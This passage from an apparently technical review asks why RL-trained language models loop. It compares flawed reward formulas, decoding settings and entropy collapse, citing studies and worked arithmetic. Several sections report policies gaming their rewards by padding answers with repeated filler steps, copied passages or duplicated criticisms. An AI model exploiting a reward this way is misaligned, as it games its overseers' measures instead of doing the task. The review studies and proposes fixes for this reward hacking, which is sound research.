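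The researchers then checked the reward on fixed text. They took a solution to a problem about sharing out 220 baseball cards and made several repetitive versions of it. One ended with a string of steps such as "Step done.", and another repeated a step from the middle. Under the summed reward, both kinds scored far higher than the original. Because this test involves no training, neither an unstable optimiser nor a language model's tendency to loop can explain the higher scores.

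Two common ways of discouraging long responses did not reliably solve the problem. Dividing the sum by the number of steps gives an average, which falls when a policy adds poor steps but rises when it repeats a step that scores above the average. Subtracting a fixed amount per step makes very poor steps lower the total, but any step that scores more than that amount still raises it. In the tests on fixed text, both formulas scored a solution higher once its last sentence was repeated enough times.

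### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two changes to the formula. The first, Clip, replaces each score r_k with

min(r_k − η, 0),

where η is a threshold. A step that scores above the threshold earns nothing, and a step below it loses points. Since no step can earn a positive amount, an extra step can never raise the total.

Delta instead pays for differences between neighbouring scores. Each step k before the last two earns r_k − r_{k+1}, the second-to-last step earns its own score r_{K−1}, and the last step earns no process reward because the check on the final answer already covers it. The total is

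(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … + (r_{K−2} − r_{K−1}) + r_{K−1} = r₁.

Every score after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these scores cancel. The total can't exceed 1, however many steps the policy writes. The scores cancel in the same way from any later step k, so the process rewards from that step onwards add up to r_k. Step k therefore gets credit for its own score and for the final answer, but not for the filler steps that follow it.

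The table applies each formula to the five opening steps from the sample, first alone and then followed by a thousand filler steps that each score 0.13. The penalty of 0.1 per step and the Clip threshold of 0.5 are invented.

| Formula | Five steps | Five steps and 1,000 fillers |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.78 | 134.78 |
| Sum, minus 0.1 per step | 4.28 | 34.28 |
| Average | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Clip | 0 | −370 |
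| Delta | 0.98 | 0.98 |

With Delta, the fillers neither raise nor lower the total reward, whereas Clip penalizes them heavily. The average looks safe here only because the fillers score so badly.

Accuracy on MATH was 30.30 per cent with Clip alone, 30.68 with Delta alone and 31.44 with both. Training no longer collapsed, but the best of these runs beat training with the reward for correct answers by less than a point. When the policy sampled its answers instead of always choosing the most likely token, combining Clip and Delta raised MATH accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points across six models, a modest gain for the work of training a process reward model.

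Another variant, which normalised the step scores to a standard scale, reached 29.66 per cent after two passes through the data but fell to 12.36 per cent by the fifth, so a short trial run would have made it look successful.

### Were the scores wrong as well?

The failed run and the repaired ones used the same process reward model. Only the formula changed, so summing the scores was necessary for the failure.

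The scores may still have been wrong. If every filler step had scored exactly 0, adding them would not have raised the sum. Gao and colleagues conclude that the process reward model "cannot effectively classify meaningless repetition as poor". The scores of the five opening steps are also suspicious, since the steps as printed contain no calculation and still score above 0.9. The process reward model was trained on solutions that a larger model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, had written for the training questions. Those solutions probably contained few steps consisting of an emoji, so the policy may well have left the support of the reward model's training data. A defender of the extrapolation explanation can fairly say that the repetition in this run required both a bad formula and lenient scores.

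However, the way the researchers labelled the training data suggests that more accurate scores might have made things worse. For each step, the larger model wrote eight continuations from that point, and the step counted as correct if at least one of them reached the right answer. A useless step in an otherwise sound solution would often pass this test, because the larger model could ignore it and finish the problem. A process reward model that predicted these labels perfectly might therefore give "Step ready." a score close to 1, and a thousand such steps would earn nearly 1,000 points instead of 130. (After several hundred fillers the larger model might lose its way, and the labels would change.)

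If new labels for the repetitive text only show whether the solution can still succeed, retraining the reward model on them could increase the reward for repetition. To discourage repetition, the labels would have to show whether each step contributes anything.

Gao and colleagues also tried an outcome reward model, which scored each solution once, at the end. It was also a learned network that misjudged some inputs, but accuracy was 30.57 per cent and responses did not become unusually long. This fits the view that rewarding each step caused the problem. It is only mild evidence, though, because the reward for correct answers was also present and may have dominated.

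### Rewards that depend on the final outcome

Zhang and colleagues found the same failure in a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained without verifiable rewards. They compared the standard process reward model (PRM) with PQM, which learns to rank the steps of a response against one another. With both, the reward rose quickly, responses lengthened, the n-gram repeat score came close to its maximum of 1, and accuracy fell. One response to a question about an arithmetic sequence ended with repetitions of "Let's solve the first 9 terms:" followed by fragments such as "Let9".

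Their alternative, conditional reward modeling (CRM), trains a network to estimate h_t, the probability that the reasoning goes wrong at step t, given that it was sound until then. The probability that a response with T steps stays sound to the end is

S = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T),

and the reward for step t is log(1 − h_t). Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the step rewards add up to log S. The total therefore depends only on the predicted chance of a right answer. Each factor is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0, and an extra step can't increase the total. If the network saw a 1 per cent risk of error in each of a thousand fillers, they would cost the policy about 10 points.

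Training with this reward did not produce the same combination of rising reward, heavy repetition and falling accuracy. The policy solved 77.8 per cent of MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, compared with 71.6 per cent for PRM and 72.0 per cent for PQM. A run with only a verifiable reward reached 76.2 per cent.

This comparison isolates the formula less well than the one between Gao and colleagues' formulas, because CRM changes both what the network learns and how training uses its output. Zhang and colleagues came closer to isolating it in another experiment, where they kept PRM and PQM but used the logarithm of each step's score as the reward. The policies still failed, but this time their responses became extremely short.

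This reversal follows from the arithmetic. The logarithm of 0.95 is about −0.05, so even a good step lowers the policy's reward slightly, and the policy can lose less by writing fewer steps. A filler step that scores 0.13 lowers the reward by about 2 points. The same kind of step score can thus lead to endless responses or overly short ones, depending on how the formula uses it, which is some of the best evidence that the formula determines the symptom.

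Zhang and colleagues also tried CRM with a reward of 1 − h_t for each step, and the result does not fit this account. The reward is never negative, so by the earlier reasoning it should have encouraged extra steps. Instead, responses again became very short, and accuracy on MATH500 was 71.4 per cent. The researchers take this as support for using the logarithm, but that does not explain why the responses shrank. Evidently, something else in a run can outweigh the incentive to write more that comes from summing positive scores.

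Limiting the reward for extra steps does not remove every other way to exploit a process reward model. Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, judges a response by its worst step, but it remained prone to reward hacking without verifiable rewards.

### Rewards built on likelihood

A reward can favour repetition without adding up steps if it measures how probable a language model finds the text. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with Llama 2 7B. They gave the policy the opening of a Wikipedia passage and rewarded its continuation y by

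r(x, y) = (1/|y|) log π₀(y | x),

where x is the opening, π₀ is a frozen language model and |y| is the number of tokens in the continuation. The reward is an average per token, so length as such earns nothing.

Human continuations scored −1.95 on average, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 per cent per token. After PPO training without a KL penalty, the policy scored −0.19, or about 83 per cent per token. A larger language model judged whether a person had written each text, giving a naturalness score of 0.73 for the human continuations and 0.01 for the policy's. In one sample, the policy continued a passage about a historic stone house in Illinois by copying the passage repeatedly.

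A language model assigns much higher probability to a copy of a passage than to the original. Suppose the tokens of a passage average a log-probability of −1.95 the first time and −0.05 in every later copy (the second figure is invented). If the passage is written five times, the average over all tokens is −0.43, and if it is written twenty times, the average is −0.15. Each new copy raises the average because it scores above the average of the text before it. Copying the prompt gives an even higher average, since the policy's first copy is already a repeat.

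The looped text is highly probable under the frozen model, and the reward reflects this correctly, so this explanation doesn't require any error in the model. The mistake is treating probability as a measure of quality.

Rita and colleagues then kept the same scorer and changed the objective. Instead of maximising r, the policy had to match the score of the human continuation y_h for the same opening:

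R(x, y) = −( r(x, y) − r(x, y_h) )².

A loop now loses points because its score is too high. The new policy's average was −1.94, almost the same as the human average, and its naturalness score was 0.33, compared with 0.20 for the model before training.

The lack of a KL penalty doesn't seem to be enough to cause such a collapse. The same group again used PPO without a KL penalty in a summarisation task, but with a reward model trained on human preferences. The summaries scored 0.98 for naturalness and did not degenerate, although they were about 95 tokens long, against 40 for the human ones. The extrapolation explanation would also predict this success, because the reward model's training data included the summarisation dataset.

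A translation study allows a comparison between a likelihood reward and a learned one. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation models against six automatic metrics, one at a time. They used minimum risk training, which generates several candidate translations of a sentence and shifts probability towards those that the metric scores highly. This method is simpler than PPO, but it gives a policy the same opportunity to exploit a flawed score.

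One of the metrics, BARTScore, is based on the probabilities that the language model BART assigns to text. A German-to-English model trained on it produced a long string of "Mallorca!" for 141 test sentences and a shorter string for another 137. BLEURT, the metric that failed to penalise repetition in Pang and colleagues' experiment, was instead trained on human ratings. An English-to-German model trained on BLEURT produced one of two nearly identical hotel reviews for 1,075 of 3,003 test sentences. The review is mostly fluent German, although it garbles a word and praises the location and the staff twice. It scored 0.87 on BLEURT when the correct translation was "123".

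Both policies had learned to produce text that scored well whatever the source sentence was, but only BARTScore, the likelihood-based metric, led to a plain loop. Yan and colleagues attribute the loops to BARTScore giving higher scores to text that is easy to generate. They trace the hotel review to the translation corpus, which contains many similar reviews and also supplied material for training BLEURT. If they are right, BLEURT scored this text highly partly because it was common in the data, which is almost the opposite of the usual claim that the reward model overrates unfamiliar text. But raters had presumably never seen a hotel review offered as a translation of "123", so the pairing was still unfamiliar.

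One weakness of this comparison is that the two examples come from opposite translation directions. Training on BLEURT was stable when the output was in English. Training on BARTScore made the other metrics fall in all six directions the researchers tested, but they show the resulting loops for only one. The choice of metric probably explains much of the difference, but the language of the output may matter too.

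When Yan and colleagues used a variant of BARTScore that rewards only the probability of the correct translation given the policy's output, they found suffixes that the policy could attach to a good translation without lowering its score. This variant does not measure how predictable the output is, so it lacks the direct incentive to repeat.

### Rewards for length and for matching points

Some formulas reward length directly. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained mathematics models without known answers by rewarding responses for having the right format and a suitable length. The length reward rises until the response reaches a fraction p of the maximum length, then falls. With p = 0.5, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 56.8 per cent on three benchmarks, compared with 53.0 per cent for training on correct answers.

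With p = 1, the reward no longer fell for long responses. Their length soon approached the limit, and the software cut them off. The formula doesn't account for what the extra words say, so a repeated paragraph gets the same reward as a new one. This creates an incentive to write more, and repetition is an easy way to do that, but truncation alone doesn't show that the responses were repetitive.

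*Chart-RVR*, by Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025), uses a stricter design to train models to answer questions about charts. A response earns one point if its length falls within a fixed window and none otherwise. A response that repeats text past the upper limit loses the point, but a policy could still pad a short answer to reach the lower limit.

Repetition can also raise a reward that counts matching items. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic, a language model that writes criticisms of two responses and picks the better one. The critic earned a point for the right choice, plus a bonus if its criticisms resembled those of a human reviewer.

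The researchers first measured resemblance by recall, the share of the human's points that the critic also made. An extra criticism can never lower recall, so the critic wrote far too many. They then used the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the critic's own points that match the human's. Late in long training runs, the critic began repeating the same criticism. Its outputs became very long and its bonus rose, but it got worse at choosing the better response.

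An invented example shows how F1 could reward repetition. Suppose the human made two points and the critic makes four, one of which matches. Precision is 0.25, recall is 0.5, and F1 is 0.33, below the 0.5 needed for the bonus. If the critic repeats the matching point three more times and the scorer counts every copy, precision rises to 0.57 and F1 to 0.53, which earns the bonus even though the critic has made no new point.

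Wang and colleagues also used a learned network to predict rewards where no human criticisms were available, and its errors may have contributed to the repetition. But they aimed their remedy at the counting, by telling the language model that compares the criticisms to check first whether the critic had repeated the same argument. This change required no new human judgments.

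## The case that loops come from the language model and its decoding

Language models looped before anyone trained them with reinforcement learning. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) tested GPT-2 Large, which had only learned to predict the next token of web pages. The model continued the openings of web documents for up to 200 tokens each. When decoding always selected the most probable next token, 73.66 per cent of the continuations ended in a loop, meaning that a phrase occurred at least three times at the end, compared with 0.28 per cent for human text.

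GPT-2 had no reward model, so its loops could not have come from a reward model extrapolating. If a policy also tended to loop after earlier training, its looping during RL is weak evidence about the reward model.

Nobody seriously doubts that models loop without RL. The harder question is whether this explains loops that become more common as RL goes on.

### Always taking the most probable token

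Decoding is the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps several partial texts at once and looks for the most probable whole. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. Holtzman and colleagues compared these methods on the same model:

| Decoding method | Texts ending in a loop (%) | Perplexity |
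|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.66 | 1.50 |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 28.94 | 1.48 |
| Sampling from the top 40 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 8.86 | 3.48 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.9 | 0.66 | 10.25 |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 0.22 | 22.73 |
| Human text | 0.28 | 12.38 |

Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token. The model assigned tokens in human text a typical probability of about 8 per cent, and tokens in its own greedy text about 67 per cent. A more thorough search for probable text would therefore not produce anything like human writing. Wide beam searches looped less, but largely because they produced shorter texts. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, so that good writing is never the most predictable.

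Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours probable tokens. The software divides each token's score by the temperature T before the softmax, so a low T widens the gaps between scores. Suppose that a model is in a loop and has only two options at each token: repeat, with probability 0.9, or leave. At temperature T the probability of repeating becomes

0.9^(1/T) / (0.9^(1/T) + 0.1^(1/T)).

At T = 1, the probability of continuing the loop at each token is 0.9, so the loop lasts 50 tokens with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.005. At T = 0.5, the per-token probability rises to 0.81/0.82, or about 0.988, and the loop lasts 50 tokens with probability 0.54. Greedy decoding, the limit as T approaches zero, never leaves the loop. The same model can thus look healthy or broken depending on the temperature, which is unrelated to its training.

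### Why repetition feeds on itself

The example keeps the probability of repeating at 0.9, but in real models it tends to rise as the loop goes on, an effect called self-reinforcement. If the probability reaches 0.99, the loop has a 0.61 chance of continuing through the next 50 tokens, even at temperature 1.

Xu, Liu and colleagues measured the effect in *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) by feeding a model up to 100 copies of a sentence and recording the probability of each token in each copy. The sentences came from Wikipedia, books and randomly generated word strings. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90 per cent of the tokens, even in the random strings. The average probability kept rising with further copies until it levelled off.

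Sentences that started out more probable rose in probability faster and reached higher levels. Greedy decoding produces these sentences, which are the most likely to lead to a loop. Sampling helps both because it produces less probable sentences and because it doesn't always choose the most probable token.

In *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023), Li, Lan and colleagues trace repetitive output to the training data. Good writing repeats names and set phrases, and a model that learns to copy them may copy too much. They split each of five datasets into six parts by how repetitive the texts were, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and the models amplified the repetition in their data more than tenfold.

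Repetitive texts may differ from other texts in many ways, so the correlation alone is not decisive. In a better-controlled second experiment, Li and colleagues kept the whole dataset but randomly hid repeated phrases from the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text. On Wikipedia articles with greedy decoding, this cut the share of repeated 2-grams from 47.05 to 9.78 per cent, compared with 3.56 per cent in human text. Hiding words without regard to repetition cut it only to 38.33 per cent. Hiding repeated phrases also raised perplexity on real text from 21.98 to 28.26. Copying evidently helps a model predict ordinary text, which is presumably why models learn it.

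Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, put the blame on the training objective. Standard training raises the probability of the next token in human text and never looks at what the model writes on its own. They added a loss of

−log(1 − p(c))

for each unwanted token c, where p(c) is the probability that the model gives it. This loss is near zero when p(c) is small and grows without limit as p(c) approaches 1. In one version, the model wrote greedy continuations, and the loss penalised every token that belonged to a repeated n-gram.

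Fine-tuning for 1,500 updates, about half of them of this kind, cut the share of repeated 4-grams from 44.2 to 13.7 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent in human text. Decoding was greedy in both cases, and perplexity hardly changed, from 25.64 to 25.42. Good perplexity before RL therefore does not rule out a strong tendency to loop.

### Students that loop more than their teachers

Looping has returned with reasoning models, which write out long chains of working, after chat models made it look solved for a while. Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students, and sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures. Every model looped at low temperature.

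Smaller models looped more. Under greedy decoding, Qwen models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76 per cent of their responses at 1.5 billion parameters and 37 per cent at 32 billion. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of OpenThinker-3 looped in 30 per cent of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4 per cent. OpenThinker-3 also looped more on harder problems, in 51 per cent of its responses to the hardest and 13 per cent of those to the easiest.

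Pipis and colleagues infer that errors in learning are a key cause of looping. A student that had copied its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop as often as its teacher. It is hard to dispute that such errors explain the difference in how often the two loop, but this doesn't establish which errors matter or why they favour repetition.

They also compared the student and teacher on the same text. They cut off OpenThinker-3's response to the letter-pairing problem where its final loop began, and had each model continue it greedily five times. The student looped every time and the teacher never did. They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and used a separate language model to check them for useful insights. It found one in 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's.

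In a response to another problem, they cut the text off after the student had begun repeating its last lines. This time all five of the teacher's greedy continuations looped too. Repetitive text can evidently make a model loop even if it rarely starts a loop by itself.

Two versions of Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning model were an exception to the link with difficulty, because they looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer, presented it, and then got stuck on sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text," so a model can loop even when it isn't stuck on a hard step.

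### How learning errors turn into loops

An account of learning errors has to explain why they lead to repetition, when they could just as well lead to nonsense. Pipis and colleagues offer a simple piece of mathematics. Suppose that at some point in an argument the teacher takes the right next step with probability 1 − p, and goes back to restate something with probability p. The right step varies from problem to problem, and the student cannot tell which of n equally common candidates is correct. Going back is the same action every time. The student's average training loss is

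−p log q₀ − (1 − p)(log q₁ + … + log qₙ)/n,

where q₀ is its probability of going back and q₁ to qₙ are its probabilities for the candidates. The loss is lowest at q₀ = p, with (1 − p)/n for each candidate.

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the student gives going back the same probability as the teacher does, 0.3, but gives each of the five candidate forward steps only 0.14. The training loss favours spreading the probability this way. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable step, so the student goes back at every opportunity and loops, even though the teacher moves forward 70 per cent of the time.

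To test this, the researchers trained small Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on walks through a graph. A start node leads to a root, from which five paths run to five end points, one of which is the goal. The training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3, so the only difficult choice was which path to take at the root. Under greedy decoding, the trained model mostly bounced between the start and the root. It reached the goal in 5.48 per cent of trials, whereas picking a path at random would have reached it in 20 per cent. On a graph with shorter paths, the model learned which path to take, and the loops almost disappeared.

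Higher temperatures stopped the loops but did not correct the model's errors in learning. In one variant, the training walks sometimes explored wrong paths. At temperature 1, the model trained on these walks reached the goal in 72.25 per cent of trials, while a perfect learner would almost always have succeeded. Its walks averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. OpenThinker-3's overlong answers at high temperature fit the same pattern.

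Loops also appeared when no step was hard to learn. In this version, the teacher picked one of the five paths at random, and if it reached a wrong end point, it went back and picked again. The trained model's probabilities were only slightly off the correct 0.2, but the errors tended to favour the same path on each return. With greedy decoding, the model took its most visited path an average of 11.84 times per trial and found the goal in 44.43 per cent of trials. Because the errors were small, sampling at a positive temperature almost solved the problem. Accuracy rose to about 99 per cent at the positive temperatures tested, and at temperature 1 the walks were as short as the teacher's.

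The greedy loops also disappeared when the training data was changed so that each path in the teacher's walks became 0.1 less probable once it had been tried.

When the training walks in the graph experiment included wrong paths, the model's probability of going back stayed roughly constant, no matter how often it had already gone back. When the researchers replaced one training walk in a thousand with an endless loop, that probability climbed towards 1 as a loop went on. A very small amount of looping text in the training data can therefore produce self-reinforcement, which is not built into the network in any simple sense. This fits the findings of Li and colleagues.

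This shows that learning errors can cause loops in a toy problem. The evidence is weaker for real models because, as Pipis and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can list their possible next steps. The argument also doesn't rule out RL as a cause. They suggest that an RL policy in effect learns from the best of several of its own attempts, so it too may imitate steps it cannot reliably find.

### Circling before copying

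*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to provoke loops, with 100 for each of seven tasks. Three tasks require long arithmetic, such as square roots to hundreds of digits, and four require long chains of dependent steps, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Duan and colleagues distinguish numerical loops, in which digits repeat for more than 500 tokens, from statement loops, in which whole sentences repeat. The table gives the percentage of LoopBench responses with each kind of loop at three temperatures for four of their models.

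| Model | Numerical, T = 0.1 | T = 0.6 | T = 1.0 | Statement, T = 0.1 | T = 0.6 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-base | 38.86 | 20.57 | 19.86 | 3.43 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 49.71 | 17.90 | 17.71 | 1.43 | 0.00 | 1.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30.64 | 17.14 | 14.86 | 61.43 | 44.86 | 3.86 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 19.71 | 27.81 | 38.86 | 33.43 | 13.43 | 9.00 |

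The base model in the first row had no instruction tuning or RL, yet it produced numerical loops at about the same rate as the others. Statement loops were common only in reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues suggest this is because the texts used to train models to reason are full of restating, checking and going back.

The figures for numerical loops need some caution because they may include correct answers, a problem the statement loops do not have. One sample problem asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros, which the definition would count as a loop if each zero were one token.

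Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, whereas Pipis and colleagues found a clear one, but their data conflict less than these conclusions suggest. At temperature 0.1, the Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs looped in 92, 76 and 67 per cent of LoopBench responses at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Pipis and colleagues saw the same trend in that family. The Qwen3 models showed no such decline, with rates between 36 and about 40 per cent. Larger models seem to loop less in some families and on some tasks, but not in all.

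The most useful finding is that the responses the researchers examined began repeating the same points well before they repeated any wording in a statement loop. The researchers represented each sentence by the model's internal activations and sorted the sentences into 200 clusters of similar meaning. Before the loop, the responses were already cycling through the same few clusters in differently worded sentences, which often opened with "Wait" or "But".

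Circling like this is associated with wrong answers more generally. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared right and wrong responses of similar length from a small reasoning model and found that the wrong ones recalculated the same numbers and contradicted themselves more often. Hard problems may cause both the circling and the wrong answers, so this doesn't show that one causes the other.

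Once verbatim repetition starts, the randomness of the next token falls almost to zero. Duan and colleagues connect this to a V-shaped attention pattern, in which the model attends mostly to the very beginning of the text and to roughly the latest 128 tokens. After a few repetitions, those recent tokens contain only the loop, so the model predicts more of it. This explanation is plausible and agrees with Xu and colleagues' measurements, but it rests on observing attention during loops. Altering the attention and checking whether the loop stops would provide stronger evidence.

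They also tried to predict statement loops from the circling stage. A simple classifier gives each sentence i a score x_i for how much the model's activations resemble those in a loop, and a running total accumulates the excess over a normal level r:

S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + x_i − r).

The detector raises an alarm when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences. Across eight models, it caught 64 to 76 per cent of loops before they began, typically more than a thousand tokens ahead, and gave false alarms on 24 to 34 per cent of normal responses. These results are impressive evidence of a warning stage, but the detector is less impressive as a tool. If one response in ten loops and the detector catches 74 per cent of loops but wrongly flags 24 per cent of other responses, only about a quarter of its alarms will be correct.

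Inserting a sentence that tells a model to conclude and answer can free it from a loop. In one experiment, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model finished its reasoning within 4,000 tokens of this insertion in 80 per cent of statement loops, and in 88 per cent when the early alarm triggered it. The weights stayed the same, so the loops must have depended heavily on the text just before them. However, a loop that a bad reward had trained into the policy might respond in the same way.

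### What decoding repairs do, and what they show

Raising the temperature gives a loop more chances to end. In LoopBench, this worked well on statement loops but poorly on numerical loops, which became more frequent in Phi-4-reasoning as the temperature rose.

Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, samples only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, GPT-2's continuations ended in loops 0.36 per cent of the time, close to the human rate. The method removes the unlikely tokens that make pure sampling incoherent, but leaves enough variety that loops seldom start.

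Nucleus sampling can make a loop harder to escape once it has started. If the repeated token reaches a probability of 0.95, it is the only token left in the set, and the chance of leaving the loop drops to zero. Duan and colleagues used a threshold of 0.9 at temperatures 0.6 and 1.0, so any token with a probability above 0.9 was certain to be chosen. This might partly explain why numerical loops survived at temperature 1, though they attribute it to a strong built-in bias towards such patterns.

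A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already occurred. The usual version divides a positive score by a constant such as 1.1. If a repeated token has a score of 20 and the only alternative, which would end the loop, has a score of 17.8, the repeated token has a probability of 0.9. The penalty lowers that probability to about 0.59 if the alternative is a new token. If both tokens have occurred before, the penalty lowers both scores, and the probability falls only to 0.88. After several thousand tokens of reasoning, most common words have occurred, so a mild penalty has little effect. Duan and colleagues applied a penalty of 1.1 to all their open models, and many of them still looped.

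If one of these repairs removes a loop, the policy still gave some probability to other text, but this doesn't rule out the reward model as a cause. A reward that mildly favoured repetition could have raised the probability of repeating from 0.5 to 0.9, and a higher temperature would still remove the loop.

A more informative test is whether loops occur at the temperature used during training. Suppose a run samples its responses at temperature 1, where loops are rare, and the finished policy loops only under greedy decoding. The reward model then scored hardly any loops during training, so high scores for loops can't have done much to reinforce them. It may still have rewarded shorter repetitions that no loop detector would count. If loops also occur at the training temperature, the reward model had plenty of chances to score them, but self-reinforcement alone could also have sustained them.

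### When looping rises during a run

Decoding settings usually stay fixed throughout an RL run, so if the share of sampled responses that loop rises from 1 per cent at the start to 30 per cent at the end, the temperature did not cause the increase. This is the main objection to the language-model explanation, and it is correct for decoding alone.

But decoding acts on the model's probabilities, and training changes those. In the two-option example, an update that raises the probability of repeating from 0.9 to 0.99 has the same effect as lowering the temperature from 1 to about 0.48. Welleck and colleagues reduced repetition under fixed greedy decoding with only 1,500 updates. Training can also increase repetition. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, whose output initially had 47.79 per cent repeated 2-grams. Training on Alpaca, a set of instructions with short,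 varied answers, lowered the figure to 15.08 per cent, while training on instructions made from Wikipedia articles raised it to 54.10 per cent.

Neither study used RL, and the reply supports only part of the original claim. If the probabilities changed during RL, something about the reward or the optimiser changed them, for example by sharpening the policy around tokens that were already probable. The language model then explains why the policy could easily start looping, but not why it did so during RL.

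However, longer responses can increase the share that loop even if the chance of starting a loop at each token stays the same. Suppose this chance is 1 in 50,000. About 2 per cent of 1,000-token responses will loop, compared with about 18 per cent of 10,000-token responses. A training run that teaches a model to reason at greater length could therefore show a ninefold increase in looping from the added length alone.

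The best way to tell whether RL caused a particular model's loops is to measure its looping before and after RL. This is possible with Phi-4-reasoning, which was trained by imitation, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which is the same model after a light round of RL. Pipis and colleagues found that, with greedy decoding, the model looped in 43 per cent of responses before RL and 45 per cent after it. On LoopBench at temperature 1, the combined rate for both kinds of loop was 47.86 per cent before RL and 43.35 per cent after it. A longer or more aggressive run might have changed more, but this model looped about as often before RL, so it would be a mistake to blame its loops on the reward.

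## The case that the optimiser narrows or destabilises the policy

A policy may loop more often after RL than before it for reasons that have little to do with the reward model. RL tends to make a policy more certain of its choices, whatever supplies the rewards. A policy that is nearly certain of every token behaves much as it would under greedy decoding, which made GPT-2 loop in most of its texts. Training can also break down suddenly, when a few updates push the policy into a state it doesn't recover from.

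Researchers have thoroughly documented that the optimiser narrows the policy, and they have worked out much of the mathematics behind it. They have measured far less often whether this narrowing leads to repetitive text, and some of the best evidence suggests that it doesn't have to.

### Entropy and its collapse

The entropy of a policy's next-token choice is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_V log p_V),

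where p_i is the probability of the i-th of the V tokens in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token is certain, and 1.39 when four tokens are equally likely. For a policy that repeats with probability 0.9 and leaves the loop with probability 0.1, it is 0.33. If the probability of repeating rises to 0.99, it falls to 0.06. During training, researchers track the average over all the tokens in a batch of responses, and entropy collapse is a fast drop of that average towards zero.

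Most experiments on entropy collapse use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO. It samples several responses to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage,

A = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Every token in a response receives that response's advantage. Before the softmax, each candidate token v has a score z_v. At each position, the update changes that score by

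Δz_v = ηA(1 − p_v) for the token the policy chose, and Δz_v = −ηA p_v for every other token,

where η is a small step size. A positive advantage therefore raises the chosen token and lowers all its rivals.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* that updates on tokens with positive advantages drive the collapse in entropy. A policy mostly chooses tokens that are already probable, so most of these updates make probable tokens even more probable. To test this, they trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on tokens with advantages of zero or more, and another only on tokens with advantages of zero or less. The first copy had an entropy of 0.015, and the second 0.884.

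The experiment is convincing, but the intuition behind it leaves something out. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, derive how one small update changes entropy when the policy chose token a:

ΔH ≈ −ηA(S_a − S̄), with S_i = p_i(H + log p_i).

S̄ is the average of S_i, weighted by probability. In the two-option example, an advantage of 1 for the probable token lowers entropy by 0.04η, while the same advantage for the improbable token raises it by 0.36η. The policy samples the probable token nine times as often, so the two effects cancel exactly. They cancel for any set of probabilities, as long as the policy trains on its own fresh samples and the advantage doesn't depend on the token sampled. Entropy falls only if probable tokens tend to have higher advantages.

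Jin and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave higher probabilities to its correct responses than to its incorrect ones even before RL. Some loss of entropy is therefore just learning, as the policy puts more probability on what it was already getting right. This is risky because GRPO doesn't distinguish decisive steps from incidental ones. If a correct response restates the same equation three times, all three copies get the same credit as the step that solved the problem.

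Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *STARE* that the entropy collapse then reinforces itself. As the policy narrows, it samples fewer of the rare tokens that would have raised entropy if they had turned out well, so there is less to counteract the next fall in entropy.

In *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) partly blame clipping, which stops PPO and GRPO from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion, often a fifth. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH problems for 240 steps, its confidence approached 100 per cent in both right and wrong answers. They argue that once a policy can solve a question, further updates on that question mostly sharpen the probabilities without improving the answers.

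Clipping can't be the whole cause, though. Luo and colleagues made a single update per batch, so no probability had moved far enough for clipping to apply, and entropy still collapsed. Jin and colleagues also made one update per batch, and entropy fell from about 0.37 to 0.118.

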